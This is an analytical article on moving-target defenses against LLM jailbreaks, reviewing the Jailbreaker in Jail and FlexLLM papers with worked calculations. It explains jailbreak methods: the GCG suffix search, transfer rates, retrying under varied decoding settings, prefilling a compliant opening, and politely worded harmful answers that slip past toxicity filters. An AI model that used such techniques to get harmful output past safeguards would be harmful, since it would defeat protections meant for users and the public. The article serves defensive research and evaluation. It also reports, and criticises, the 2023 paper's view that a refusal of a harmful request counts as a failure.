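# Moving target defense against LLM jailbreaks by randomizing model choice and decoding settings

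## Jailbreaks, moving targets and how a model picks its words

A moving target defense is a security method that keeps changing a system's configuration so that an attack fitted to one configuration fails on another. Since 2023, researchers have tried this method on chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs), programs that write text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. They aim to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give harmful output that it was trained to refuse.

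The two kinds of randomization come from separate papers, both co-written by Bocheng Chen and Qiben Yan of Michigan State University. *Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) randomized the choice of model. Its system sends each question to eight models and picks at random among the answers that pass a filter. It does not change the decoding settings, which govern how a model picks each next token. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) randomized those settings for a single model, along with the operator's standing instructions to it.

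### Jailbreaks and transfer

People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, which took some ingenuity. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and alters the string piece by piece, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search needs access to a model's internals, so they ran it on two families of small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. They then sent the resulting strings to commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see.

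The figures below measure transfer, which is the success of an adversarial prompt on a model other than the one the attacker built it for. Each figure is the percentage of 388 harmful requests that a chatbot complied with.

| Chatbot | Request alone | Best short string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
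| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

Transfer was strong but very uneven. Zou and colleagues suspect that the attack worked best on the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that, past a certain point, a longer search could keep improving the string on the open models while lowering its success elsewhere. As the last column shows, an attacker who can send four strings instead of one nearly doubles the success rate on GPT-3.5. For PaLM-2, which ran with random sampling, the team checked eight completions per prompt and counted a success if any complied.

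A chatbot in 2023 was an easy target because it was one model with one configuration, and an attacker could send it as many questions as they wanted. The FlexLLM paper by Chen and colleagues starts from the observation that an attacker can query a fixed model until they know enough to break it, and that a prompt that works once keeps working for as long as the model stays the same.

Studies of jailbreaks report an attack success rate but define it differently. Zou and colleagues define it as the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen and colleagues define it as the share of responses to adversarial prompts that are malicious. They also report a refusal rate, the share of responses that explicitly decline to answer. The two rates need not sum to 100%, because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. Both are necessary, since a chatbot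 that declined every question would have an attack success rate of 0% but be useless.

### Moving targets before chatbots

Moving target defense comes from computer security. Many attacks on software depend on knowing where in memory a piece of code sits. Address space layout randomization places a program's code and data at random positions, so an attacker has to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. The Linux project PaX first implemented it in 2001, and most operating systems now use it. Defenders can also change network addresses. *Resource versus Responsiveness* (2026) describes a controller that gives each protected machine a new virtual address every 60 seconds, while connections already open keep their old address.

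The idea reached machine learning through image classifiers. An attacker can make a neural network mislabel an image with changes too small for a person to see. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) defends against this by picking a network at random from a pool for each image. *HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger pool of ten networks. It draws four for each input, which allows 210 combinations, and combines their outputs by vote.

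### What the defense depends on

Randomizing the model and decoding settings helps only if an attack is specific to one configuration, the attacker can't tell which configuration is active, and retrying is difficult or limited.

Specificity is the opposite of transfer, and Sengupta and colleagues gave it a measure, which they call differential immunity. For each attack $u$, let $H_u$ be the percentage of images that the worst-hit network mislabels, and $L_u$ the percentage for the least affected network. Their formula then simplifies to

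$$\delta = \min_u \left(1 - \frac{L_u}{H_u + 1}\right)$$

δ approaches 1 when every attack greatly reduces one network's accuracy but barely affects another's, and it approaches 0 when some attack greatly reduces the accuracy of all of them. The three networks tested on handwritten digits had quite different architectures, yet δ was only 0.29. The attack built for the convolutional network fooled it on 88.4% of images and fooled the least affected network on 63.6%.

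Because attacks transferred so well between the networks, choosing one at random helped little. The best of the three networks mislabeled 88% of images under its worst-case attack. A uniform draw from the pool lowered that to 76%, and a draw with weights from a game-theoretic calculation lowered it to 70%. A uniform draw can even do worse than a single network. After the team retrained the networks to resist attacks, the strongest remaining attack fooled them on 20%, 10% and 40% of images, an average of about 23%. The convolutional network alone never did worse than 20%. A random draw averages over the weak models as well as the strong ones, so a defender with one clearly more robust model may do better to use only that model.

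Hiding which configuration is running is harder than it looks, because configurations can differ in ways an outsider can measure. *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense* (Sengupta and Chowdhary, July 2026) tested this on two systems in Amazon's cloud. One rotated among four versions of Python. Three of them answered within 0.06 milliseconds of one another, but version 3.11 was 0.378 milliseconds slower than the fastest. An attacker with a machine in a neighboring part of the same cloud can measure that gap and always recognize version 3.11. That leaves three versions the attacker can't tell apart, instead of the four the defender had counted on.

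The other system combined three web servers, three Python versions and three databases, for a nominal 27 configurations. It gave nine-way anonymity against an attacker able to resolve 1.9 milliseconds, but only three-way against one with much finer resolution, since the databases differed by several milliseconds. The Python versions were now indistinguishable because every request spent about 8 milliseconds waiting for the database, which hid the difference between them. Both results come from one provider and one region, with an attacker who measured only timing.

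Timing attacks of this sort take many requests. The time for a single request to the Python system varied by 1.2 to 1.4 milliseconds, several times the gap, and it took 500 requests per version to average the noise down to about 0.06 milliseconds. The uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of probes, so random delays only slow a persistent attacker, whereas frequent rotation limits how many probes can reach one configuration. Both chatbot defenses make a fresh random choice of configuration for every query. Knowing which configuration produced the last answer therefore doesn't help an attacker predict the next one, and the defenses depend mostly on specificity and on how hard it is to retry.

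Chatbots differ most from the older examples in how little a failed attempt sets the attacker back. Suppose a prompt works on exactly one of eight equally likely configurations. One attempt succeeds with probability 1/8, and $n$ independent attempts succeed at least once with probability $1-(7/8)^n$: 74% after ten tries and 93% after twenty. If the defender had always used one of the seven resistant configurations, the prompt would never have worked. The same calculation applies to memory randomization, but with far larger numbers. Even so, on 2004 hardware an attacker could guess through 16 bits of randomization, about 65,000 positions, within minutes if the program restarted after each crash. Some systems respond by blocking a program that has crashed too often, but a failed jailbreak doesn't cause a crash, and the attacker can just ask again.

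Persistent attackers also learn from failure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a related problem, in which inputs hijack a model's instructions, here to make it leak secrets. Its automated attacker revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds based on the defender's replies, and eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. According to Tahayori and colleagues, Morphence, a 2021 defense for classifiers, limits how long attackers can probe the same models by retiring its whole pool after a set number of queries.

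### How a model picks its next token

At each step a language model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the probabilities stay as the model computed them. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and close to zero the model picks the top token almost every time. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Changing the temperature from 1 to $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

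Two further settings cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the number it keeps varies from step to step. In both cases, if $S$ is the set that remains, the new probabilities are

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \text{ for } i \text{ in } S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

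The remaining decoding setting that matters here, the length limit, caps the number of tokens in a reply and leaves the probabilities alone.

In this example, a model has received a harmful request and has four candidates for the first token of its reply. "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sorry" lead toward a refusal, while "Sure" and "Here" lead toward compliance. Each column after the first set of probabilities changes one setting and leaves the others off.

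| First token | Original (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| "Sorry" | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.11 |
| "Here" | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The chance of a compliant opening is 15% before any setting is changed. It is 3% at the low temperature, 30% at the high one and zero with $k=2$. Now suppose a jailbreak has reversed the order, so that "Sure" has 0.60, "Here" 0.25, "I" 0.10 and "Sorry" 0.05. The cutoff at $k=2$ then removes both refusals and guarantees a compliant opening, while the high temperature lowers the chance of one only from 85% to 70%. Whether a setting is safe therefore depends on how the prompt has changed the probabilities.

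### Why the first words matter

A single token can matter because the model often does not change course after it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested models without any safety training on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when each reply was forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" before the model continued. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had learned from ordinary text that an opening apology is seldom followed by what was requested.

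The effect also works in reverse. When Qi and colleagues started the replies of safety-trained models with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Safety training had changed the models' next-token probabilities mostly at the first few positions. This explains why the search by Zou and colleagues targets only an agreeable opening. It also explains why an attacker can succeed without a special prompt, by asking the same harmful question many times under varied temperature, top-k and top-p until one reply doesn't open with a refusal. This use of random decoding as an attack was known before anyone proposed random decoding as a defense.

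Training may be reducing this weakness, though *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that most safety methods still rely too heavily on the opening tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method whose effect extends further into the reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, on average over three models.

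An operator who builds a service on another company's model works through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns replies. The operator can usually write a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, but can no longer count on being able to change the decoding settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change. The documentation for Kimi, a Chinese model family, lists temperature and top-p as fixed on the newest model in its table. OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept these settings either, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's user forum, though GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning is off. On models like these, an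 operator can still vary the system prompt but not how the model samples its words.

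## Choosing at random among the answers of eight models

Chen and colleagues' 2023 system makes its random choice after every model has answered, whereas MTDeep picks one network at random and runs only that one.

### The algorithm

The operator supplies a set of language models and fixes two numbers in advance, a balancing factor α and a threshold t. For each query, the system then does the following:

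1. It sends the query to every model and collects the answers.
2. It gives each answer a quality score and a toxicity score, and combines them as

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} - \alpha \times \text{toxicity}$$

3. It keeps the answers that score above t.
4. It returns one of the remaining answers at random.

The toxicity score comes from the Perspective API, run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which rates text from 0 to 1. A larger α gives toxicity more weight relative to an answer's quality. Chen and colleagues don't report the values they used for α and t, so nobody can reproduce their filter exactly. They also don't say what the system should do when no answer passes. The algorithm scores each answer without comparing it with the others, although their abstract describes answers that align with the outputs of several models.

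The quality score has two parts, and the first detects refusals. Chen and colleagues labeled answers by hand as helpful or as refusals and trained a classifier on the labels. It represents an answer by its n-grams, which are short runs of words, and gives each one a TF-IDF weight (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In the standard form, the weight of term $w$ in answer $d$ is

$$x_w = \text{tf}(w,d) \times \log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

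where $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is how often the term occurs in the answer, $N$ is the number of answers in the collection and $n_w$ is the number that contain the term. A phrase found in almost every answer gets a weight near zero. A naive Bayes classifier then estimates the probability of each label $c$, treating the terms as independent of one another:

$$P(c \mid d) \propto P(c) \prod_w P(w \mid c)^{x_w}$$

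"I cannot" pushes the estimate toward refusal because it is common in refusals and rare elsewhere.

The second part measures whether the answer fits the question. BERT, an older language model often used to represent text as vectors, turns the question into a vector $q$ and the answer into a vector $r$. The system takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,r) = \frac{q \cdot r}{\|q\|\,\|r\|}$$

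A value close to 1 suggests the answer is on topic. Chen and colleagues combine the two parts into one quality score but don't give the formula.

Neither part of the quality score penalizes harm. An answer that carries out a harmful request is not a refusal and stays on topic, so it should score high, and only the toxicity term can exclude it.

The scores below are invented to show how the filter works. Eight models have answered a jailbreak. Quality is the mean of the two parts, α is 1 and t is 0.5.

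| Answer | Not a refusal | Coherence | Quality | Toxicity | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.35 | no |
| B: refusal | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.32 | no |
| C: refusal | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.35 | no |
| D: off topic | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | no |
| E: safe and useful | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.81 | yes |
| F: safe and useful | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.80 | yes |
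| G: harmful, abusive wording | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | no |
| H: harmful, polite wording | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.86 | yes |

The filter removes the refusals, the off-topic answer and the abusive one. It keeps H, which is harmful but politely worded, so the user has a one in three chance of receiving it. Raising α far enough above 7 would remove H, but the filter would drop E first because E has the same toxicity score and slightly lower quality.

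### What the toxicity score measures

An answer like H is a realistic problem because Perspective was built to moderate online comments. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Calm instructions for something dangerous may not fit that definition. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and criticize studies that use the toxicity score as a measure of LLM safety without acknowledging this mismatch.

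The service also rates text without its context, since the 2023 system gives it the answer but not the question. It scores only the first 501 characters, a limit its published documentation doesn't mention. Chatbot answers are often much longer, and anything harmful after that point doesn't affect the score. If the service wrongly rates a good answer as toxic, the filter discards it. In Jigsaw's early tests, the service rated harmless sentences as toxic merely because they named an identity such as being gay.

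A fixed threshold is also hard to maintain when the scores can change. Jigsaw retrained the model without providing version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number rated toxic. An operator who had tuned t on the older scores would have had a more permissive filter even with t unchanged.

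Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but it will stay active only until December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Anyone who wants to build the 2023 system now needs a different scorer and new values for α and t. A classifier trained to recognize harmful instructions would suit the purpose better than one trained on rude comments.

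### The evaluation

Chen and colleagues tested eight models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Google Bard, a model identified only as "Anthropic", Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) on Hugging Face, and the 7-billion version again on Perplexity. None of these models is current. Half of them are versions of Llama 2, and related models are more likely to share a weakness.

The researchers used four adversarial prompts. Three attach different text to the same harmful request, for a plan to destroy humanity. The fourth is a word game that gives ordinary words new meanings and asks the model to decode a sentence. The researchers labeled each answer by hand as a refusal, malicious, or instructive (useful and coherent). They don't report how many people labeled the answers or how often the labelers agreed.

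The paper reports its results as percentages, all multiples of 12.5. This is consistent with one answer per model per prompt, or 32 answers in all, and the counts below assume that.

| Prompt | Malicious | Refusals | Instructive | Attack success rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
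| 4 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| All four | 5 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 15 of 32 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| With the defense | not given | not given | not given | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main claim is that the defense cuts attack success from 37.5% to 0% and refusals from 50% to 0%, but the two starting figures come from different prompts. Of the four prompts, the one with 37.5% attack success had the lowest refusal rate. Across all 32 answers, attack success was 15.6%.

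The fourth prompt contains an encoded sentence and the key to decode it. The decoded sentence is harmless and includes none of the violent words in the key. Yet this prompt produced three of the five answers counted as malicious in the whole evaluation, and the paper doesn't explain why. The printed text may be only the first turn of a longer attack.

It is also unclear how many trials lie behind the defense's two zeros. If the system answered each prompt once, 0% means none out of four. Picking at random with no filter at all would avoid a malicious answer on all four prompts with probability

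$$\frac{7}{8} \times 1 \times \frac{7}{8} \times \frac{5}{8} \approx 0.48$$

With only four trials, the fall in attack success alone would be very weak evidence for the defense. But an unfiltered pick would avoid both successful attacks and refusals on all four prompts only about 5% of the time, so the zero rates for both suggest that the filter was working.

The refusal classifier detected up to 100% of refusals on these prompts. But the data contained only 12 refusals, so even with a perfect score, the true detection rate could be as low as 78% at the 95% confidence level. The paper doesn't mention testing the classifier on held-out answers or report how often it mistook a useful answer for a refusal.

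### What the random choice contributes

The counts allow a simple check on where the protection comes from, one that Chen and colleagues don't make. Suppose the system skipped the filter and returned any of the eight answers with equal probability. If model $j$ gives a malicious answer with probability $p_j$, the attack succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} p_j$$

which is the average over the pool. On the fourth prompt that is 3 in 8, or 37.5%, exactly the rate in the paper's table for the undefended models. Random choice alone leaves the attack success rate where it was, so the fall to 0% has to come from the filter.

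Retries raise that rate, as with any fresh random draw. Over five attempts at the fourth prompt, the chance of at least one malicious answer is

$$1 - \left(\frac{5}{8}\right)^5 \approx 0.90$$

If the operator picked one model at random and kept using it, and that model answered consistently, the risk would stay at 37.5% no matter how many times the attacker asked.

Some of the models may not have needed the defense against these attacks. Five malicious answers can come from at most five models, so at least three of the eight gave none. An operator using only one of those three would also have had a 0% attack success rate on these prompts, with a single model call. That model might have refused often, but we can't tell because the paper reports results by prompt, not by model.

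Random choice may add little once the filter has run. Every prompt drew at least three instructive answers, so a perfect filter would always have left something safe to return. Returning the first answer that passed, or the highest-scoring one, would then give the same two zeros as a random pick.

The choice matters only when the filter makes mistakes. If the filter lets through $m$ malicious answers and $s$ safe ones, a random pick is malicious with probability $m/(m+s)$. Suppose it had missed one of the three malicious answers to the fourth prompt and kept all four instructive ones. The attack would then succeed 20% of the time on one attempt and 67% of the time within five. Always returning the highest-scoring answer would give the same outcome on every attempt if the answers and scores didn't change. In the invented example, this would be worse than a random pick on the first attempt,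 because the harmful answer H has the top score. Random choice therefore gives some protection against a bad ranking, but that protection shrinks quickly if the attacker can retry.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for choosing at random. They expect more diverse and contextually appropriate answers, and they regard uncertainty itself as a source of security. Diversity may please users, but it doesn't stop an attack. Uncertainty is more likely to help, because an attacker who refines a prompt from one reply to the next would get feedback from a different model each time, which should slow the search. The evaluation doesn't test this, since it used four fixed prompts and no adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defense). An attacker who knew about the filter would focus on getting a harmful answer past the toxicity score, and would need only one of the eight models to produce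 it.

The paper also doesn't compare the defense with the filter alone, which would isolate the effect of randomness. It reports no results on ordinary questions either, although preserving performance on them is one of its stated aims. If all eight answers to an ordinary question pass the filter, the reply comes from a version of Llama 2 half the time and from ChatGPT 4 only one time in eight, so someone used to the strongest model in the pool would usually get an answer from a weaker one.

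Chen and colleagues concede that a full assessment needs more commercial models and more adversarial examples, and that different models may produce the same answer.

### Is a refusal a failure?

The 2023 system tries to filter out refusals, even of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues want a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, and they argue that a model that declines an unsafe prompt gives up helpfulness for harmlessness. They think the best reply engages with the user without providing anything dangerous.

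That is reasonable for a harmless question that merely looks suspicious. It fits the fourth prompt as printed, because the decoded sentence gives a model no reason to refuse. It is much less convincing for a request for a plan to destroy humanity. Safety training teaches models to refuse such requests, and the user loses nothing of value when they do. A safe alternative answer might be better than a refusal, but the paper doesn't list the 15 answers it counted as instructive, so readers can't judge whether they were both useful and safe.

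Removing refusals also reduces safety, because it excludes the most reliably harmless answers from the random choice. If the filter removed only the refusals, the chance of picking a malicious answer would rise from 12.5% to 25% on the first prompt, from 12.5% to 20% on the third and from 37.5% to 43% on the fourth. Filtering by toxicity score has to offset that increase before it provides any net protection.

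The same view of refusals explains why the system doesn't take a vote. In n-version programming, several teams write separate programs for the same task and the system compares their outputs. Chen and colleagues consider this hard to apply to chatbots because so many of the answers may be harmful or refusals. But in their own counts, malicious answers were never the most common type. A vote by type would have produced a refusal on the first prompt, a tie between refusals and instructive answers on the second, and an instructive answer on the other two. Voting would need a dependable way to sort the answers, as the filter already does.

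Two of the three authors later changed their goal. In the December 2024 FlexLLM paper, Chen and colleagues state that their defense aims to make models refuse jailbreaks. The 0% refusal rate that counted as a success in 2023 would be a failure by that standard. A fair test of either system needs both harmful requests, which it may refuse, and ordinary requests, which it should answer.

### Cost

Each query requires eight model calls, and the system then scores the eight answers with Perspective, the refusal classifier and BERT. An attacker who tries a prompt five times causes 40 model calls.

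Most of the delay should come from the models. Hartmann and colleagues put Perspective's response time at 100 milliseconds, so scoring eight answers one after another would add about 0.8 seconds. If the system calls the models one at a time, as the algorithm's loop is written, the user waits for the sum of their response times. Calling them in parallel reduces the wait to the slowest model's response time. Either way, the user can't start reading an answer while a model is still writing it, because the system has to score complete answers before it chooses one.

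Chen and colleagues chart the accumulated time for each prompt, but in the text they neither state it in seconds nor compare it with a single model's time. They acknowledge that the amount of computation needs attention before the system is practical, and suggest considering response time when selecting models.

The later work drops the pool of models. In the FlexLLM paper, Chen and colleagues object that ensembles of language models cost too much to train and run, and they don't cite the 2023 system. A footnote in Chen's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Security Enhancements for LLM-Based Chatbots*, describes one chapter as based on *Jailbreaker in Jail*, but the defense in that chapter is FlexLLM, which needs only one model call per query.

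## Drawing decoding settings and system prompts at random

Chen and colleagues designed FlexLLM for operators who have just API access to a model, so it changes only the decoding settings and the system prompt. They assume an attacker who prepares prompts on an open model and sends them to the target. They want the target to refuse those prompts and to answer ordinary ones as well as it does without the defense.

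### Setting up the defense

Before launch, the operator tests the model under every combination of four settings.

| Setting | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.10 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05 | 19 |
| Top-p | 0.70 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05 | 7 |
| Top-k | 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 | 6 |
| Length limit (tokens) | 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 | 5 |

That makes 19 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 3,990 combinations. Under each one, the operator sends the model harmful requests from AdvBench, a test set that Zou and colleagues published with their attack, and counts the replies that contain "I'm sorry". A combination $c$ with $r_c$ such refusals gets the weight

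$$w_c = \frac{1}{r_c + 1}$$

The algorithm divides each weight by the sum of all the weights to get a probability. It then adds new combinations close to the existing ones, drawing them from a normal distribution centered on each original. It drops any that fall outside the grid's range and gives the rest the original's probability. Chen and colleagues don't report the variance, which would have to differ between settings because temperature runs from 0.1 to 1 and top-k from 10 to 500.

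The system prompts come from a separate pool. ChatGPT rephrases the sentence "You are a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" and may change up to ten words, which is enough to replace all of it. The operator tests each version on AdvBench, discards those that do poorly and keeps the rest for further rephrasing. The paper doesn't give the size of the pool.

For each user query, the system draws a combination of settings, adds a system prompt and calls the model once.

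### Which settings the weights favor

Suppose the operator tests 50 harmful requests. A combination that produces 49 refusals gets a weight of 1/50, or 0.02, while one that produces only 9 gets 1/10, or 0.10. The system would use the riskier combination five times as often, which defeats the purpose of the defense. Counting the replies that aren't refusals would fix this by giving the safer combination a weight of 1/2 and the riskier one 1/42.

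The explanation matches the formula, so this is more than a slip in notation. Chen and colleagues write that the step identifies settings that may be "overly cautious" and makes them less likely to be chosen, which was the goal of the 2023 system. Elsewhere, they describe the same step as a way to find less secure settings. The code they ran may have weighted the settings correctly, but readers can't tell. The printed pseudocode wouldn't run as written, because its list of probabilities grows longer than the list of settings.

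Searching for a single phrase is also a poor way to count refusals. In the paper's example of a failed attack, the model declines with "However, I'm unable", which the search would miss.

Even with correct weights, no setting in the grid makes the model less likely to pick its top token than plain sampling at temperature 1 does. Chen and colleagues reason that a higher temperature, top-k or top-p lowers the chance of picking the top token, so a jailbreak that has made an agreeable opening likely should fail more often. But the grid's temperatures stop at 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and top-k and top-p can only remove unlikely tokens. In the earlier example of a successful jailbreak, the two compliant openings had a combined probability of 85%, and no combination in the grid lowers it. A temperature of 0.5 raises it to 97%, and a top-p of 0.7 raises it to 100%. Against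 a prompt like that, FlexLLM's settings would improve on always taking the top token, but not on plain sampling at temperature 1.

### Results on five models

Chen and colleagues tested five open 7-billion-parameter models: Vicuna, Llama 2, Guanaco, Falcon and Dolphin, an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. They used four attacks. GCG, by Zou and colleagues, runs an automated search for strings, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, PAIR has another language model revise them, and DeepInception places a request inside nested fictional scenarios. The adversarial prompts, 50 per attack, came from *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes its own defense. The attack success rate here is the share of these prompts that succeed.

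Averaged over the four attacks, FlexLLM cut the rate from 33% to 15% on Dolphin and from 9% to 3% on Vicuna. On the other three models, the rate was 3% or less before any defense. The table gives the unrounded averages, along with those for two simpler versions that Chen and colleagues tested. One keeps a single combination of settings, and the other draws settings at random without the weighting.

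| Model | No defense | One fixed combination | Random settings | FlexLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.5% | 50.5% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 8.5% | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Guanaco | 0% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Falcon | 0% | 10.5% | 3.5% | 0% or 2.5% |

Falcon has two figures for FlexLLM because the paper's tables disagree. One reports that no DeepInception prompts succeeded, and the other reports 10%.

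Chen and colleagues compare FlexLLM with six other defenses and call it the most effective on three of the models. It beats all six only on Dolphin. On Llama 2 it ties with two, and on Guanaco and Falcon its main results are the same as with no defense. On Vicuna, two of the six do slightly better.

The paper's headline result is a fall in attack success from 74% to 0%. The 74% is DeepInception's success rate against Dolphin under a different defense, retokenization, which splits words into smaller tokens. With no defense, the rate was 10%.

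The comparison on Dolphin is also uneven. The rates for the undefended model and the other six defenses come from stronger attacks that control the decoding settings as well as the prompt. Chatbot users usually can't change those settings. When the attacks controlled only the prompt, the undefended average was 20%, so FlexLLM's 14.5% is a much smaller improvement. In-context defense, which shows the model an example of a refusal, averaged 11.5% on those attacks, better than FlexLLM.

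Two tables match FlexLLM's results on Dolphin to different attacks. The main table gives success rates of 32% for PAIR, 10% for AutoDAN, 16% for GCG and 0% for DeepInception. The table for attacks that choose decoding settings gives the same four numbers in the same order, but for DeepInception, GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. At least one table must be mislabeled. If the main table is wrong, FlexLLM raised DeepInception's success rate from 10% to 32%, and the 0% in the headline is an error.

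### The undefended rates are surprisingly low

Chen and colleagues took their prompts from Xu and colleagues, yet the two teams report very different attack success rates for the same undefended models. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report a third set of figures for Vicuna in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They generated their own prompts with the same four attacks and scored the replies in three ways. The first counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, as Xu and colleagues did. The second uses a classifier, trained on people's preferences between replies, to rate how risky a reply is. The third uses a language model to judge whether the reply gives specific and convincing help.

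| Attack on undefended Vicuna | Xu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues, refusal phrases | Nguyen and colleagues, classifier | Nguyen and colleagues, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 8% | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 8% | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| PAIR | 88% | 18% | 96% | 44% | 34% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 78% | 0% | 32% |

The gap is just as wide on Guanaco and Falcon, where Xu and colleagues found rates of 72% to 100% and Chen and colleagues found 0% for every attack.

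Scoring may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues don't specify how they judged the replies in their main tests, and phrase lists can greatly exaggerate success. Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when scored with the phrase list and 2.7% when scored with the model judge. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies they reviewed, the model had merely translated the request back into English.

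Stricter scoring can't account for the whole gap, though. By the model judge's scoring, the four attacks in the table still succeeded 32% to 64% of the time on Vicuna. The classifier detected few or no successes for AutoDAN and DeepInception, which is close to what Chen and colleagues found, but by its scoring GCG succeeded 36% of the time and PAIR 44%. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate harm from 1 to 5, and the undefended Vicuna replies averaged between 3.6 and 4.9.

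A different system prompt could have weakened some of the attacks, since GCG tunes its strings to one exact configuration. This is a less likely explanation for DeepInception, which uses a ready-made template not tuned to Vicuna. SafeDecoding's results are also odd. It cut the success rates of all four attacks on Vicuna to 4% or less in tests by Xu and colleagues, but made no difference on four of the five models in tests by Chen and colleagues. This suggests a problem with the test setup and leaves Dolphin as the only model on which FlexLLM faced attacks that often worked.

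### What the random settings contribute

On all five models, drawing settings at random without the weighting gave a higher average attack success rate than no defense. It did about as well as keeping one fixed combination, except on Falcon, where it did better. Changing the settings for every query therefore gave little or no protection by itself.

FlexLLM's advantage must come from the weights, the added combinations or the system prompts. If the weights worked as printed, the system prompts are the most likely source. Chen and colleagues ran one version that varied only the system prompt and another that varied only the settings, but they report only the versions' speed and text quality, not their attack success rates. The missing success rates matter most to operators of newer models that ignore temperature and top-p.

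Random settings can backfire because models decide less consistently whether to refuse a harmful request at higher temperatures. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request five times at each of four temperatures. On average, the decision to refuse, comply or partly comply changed between attempts for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

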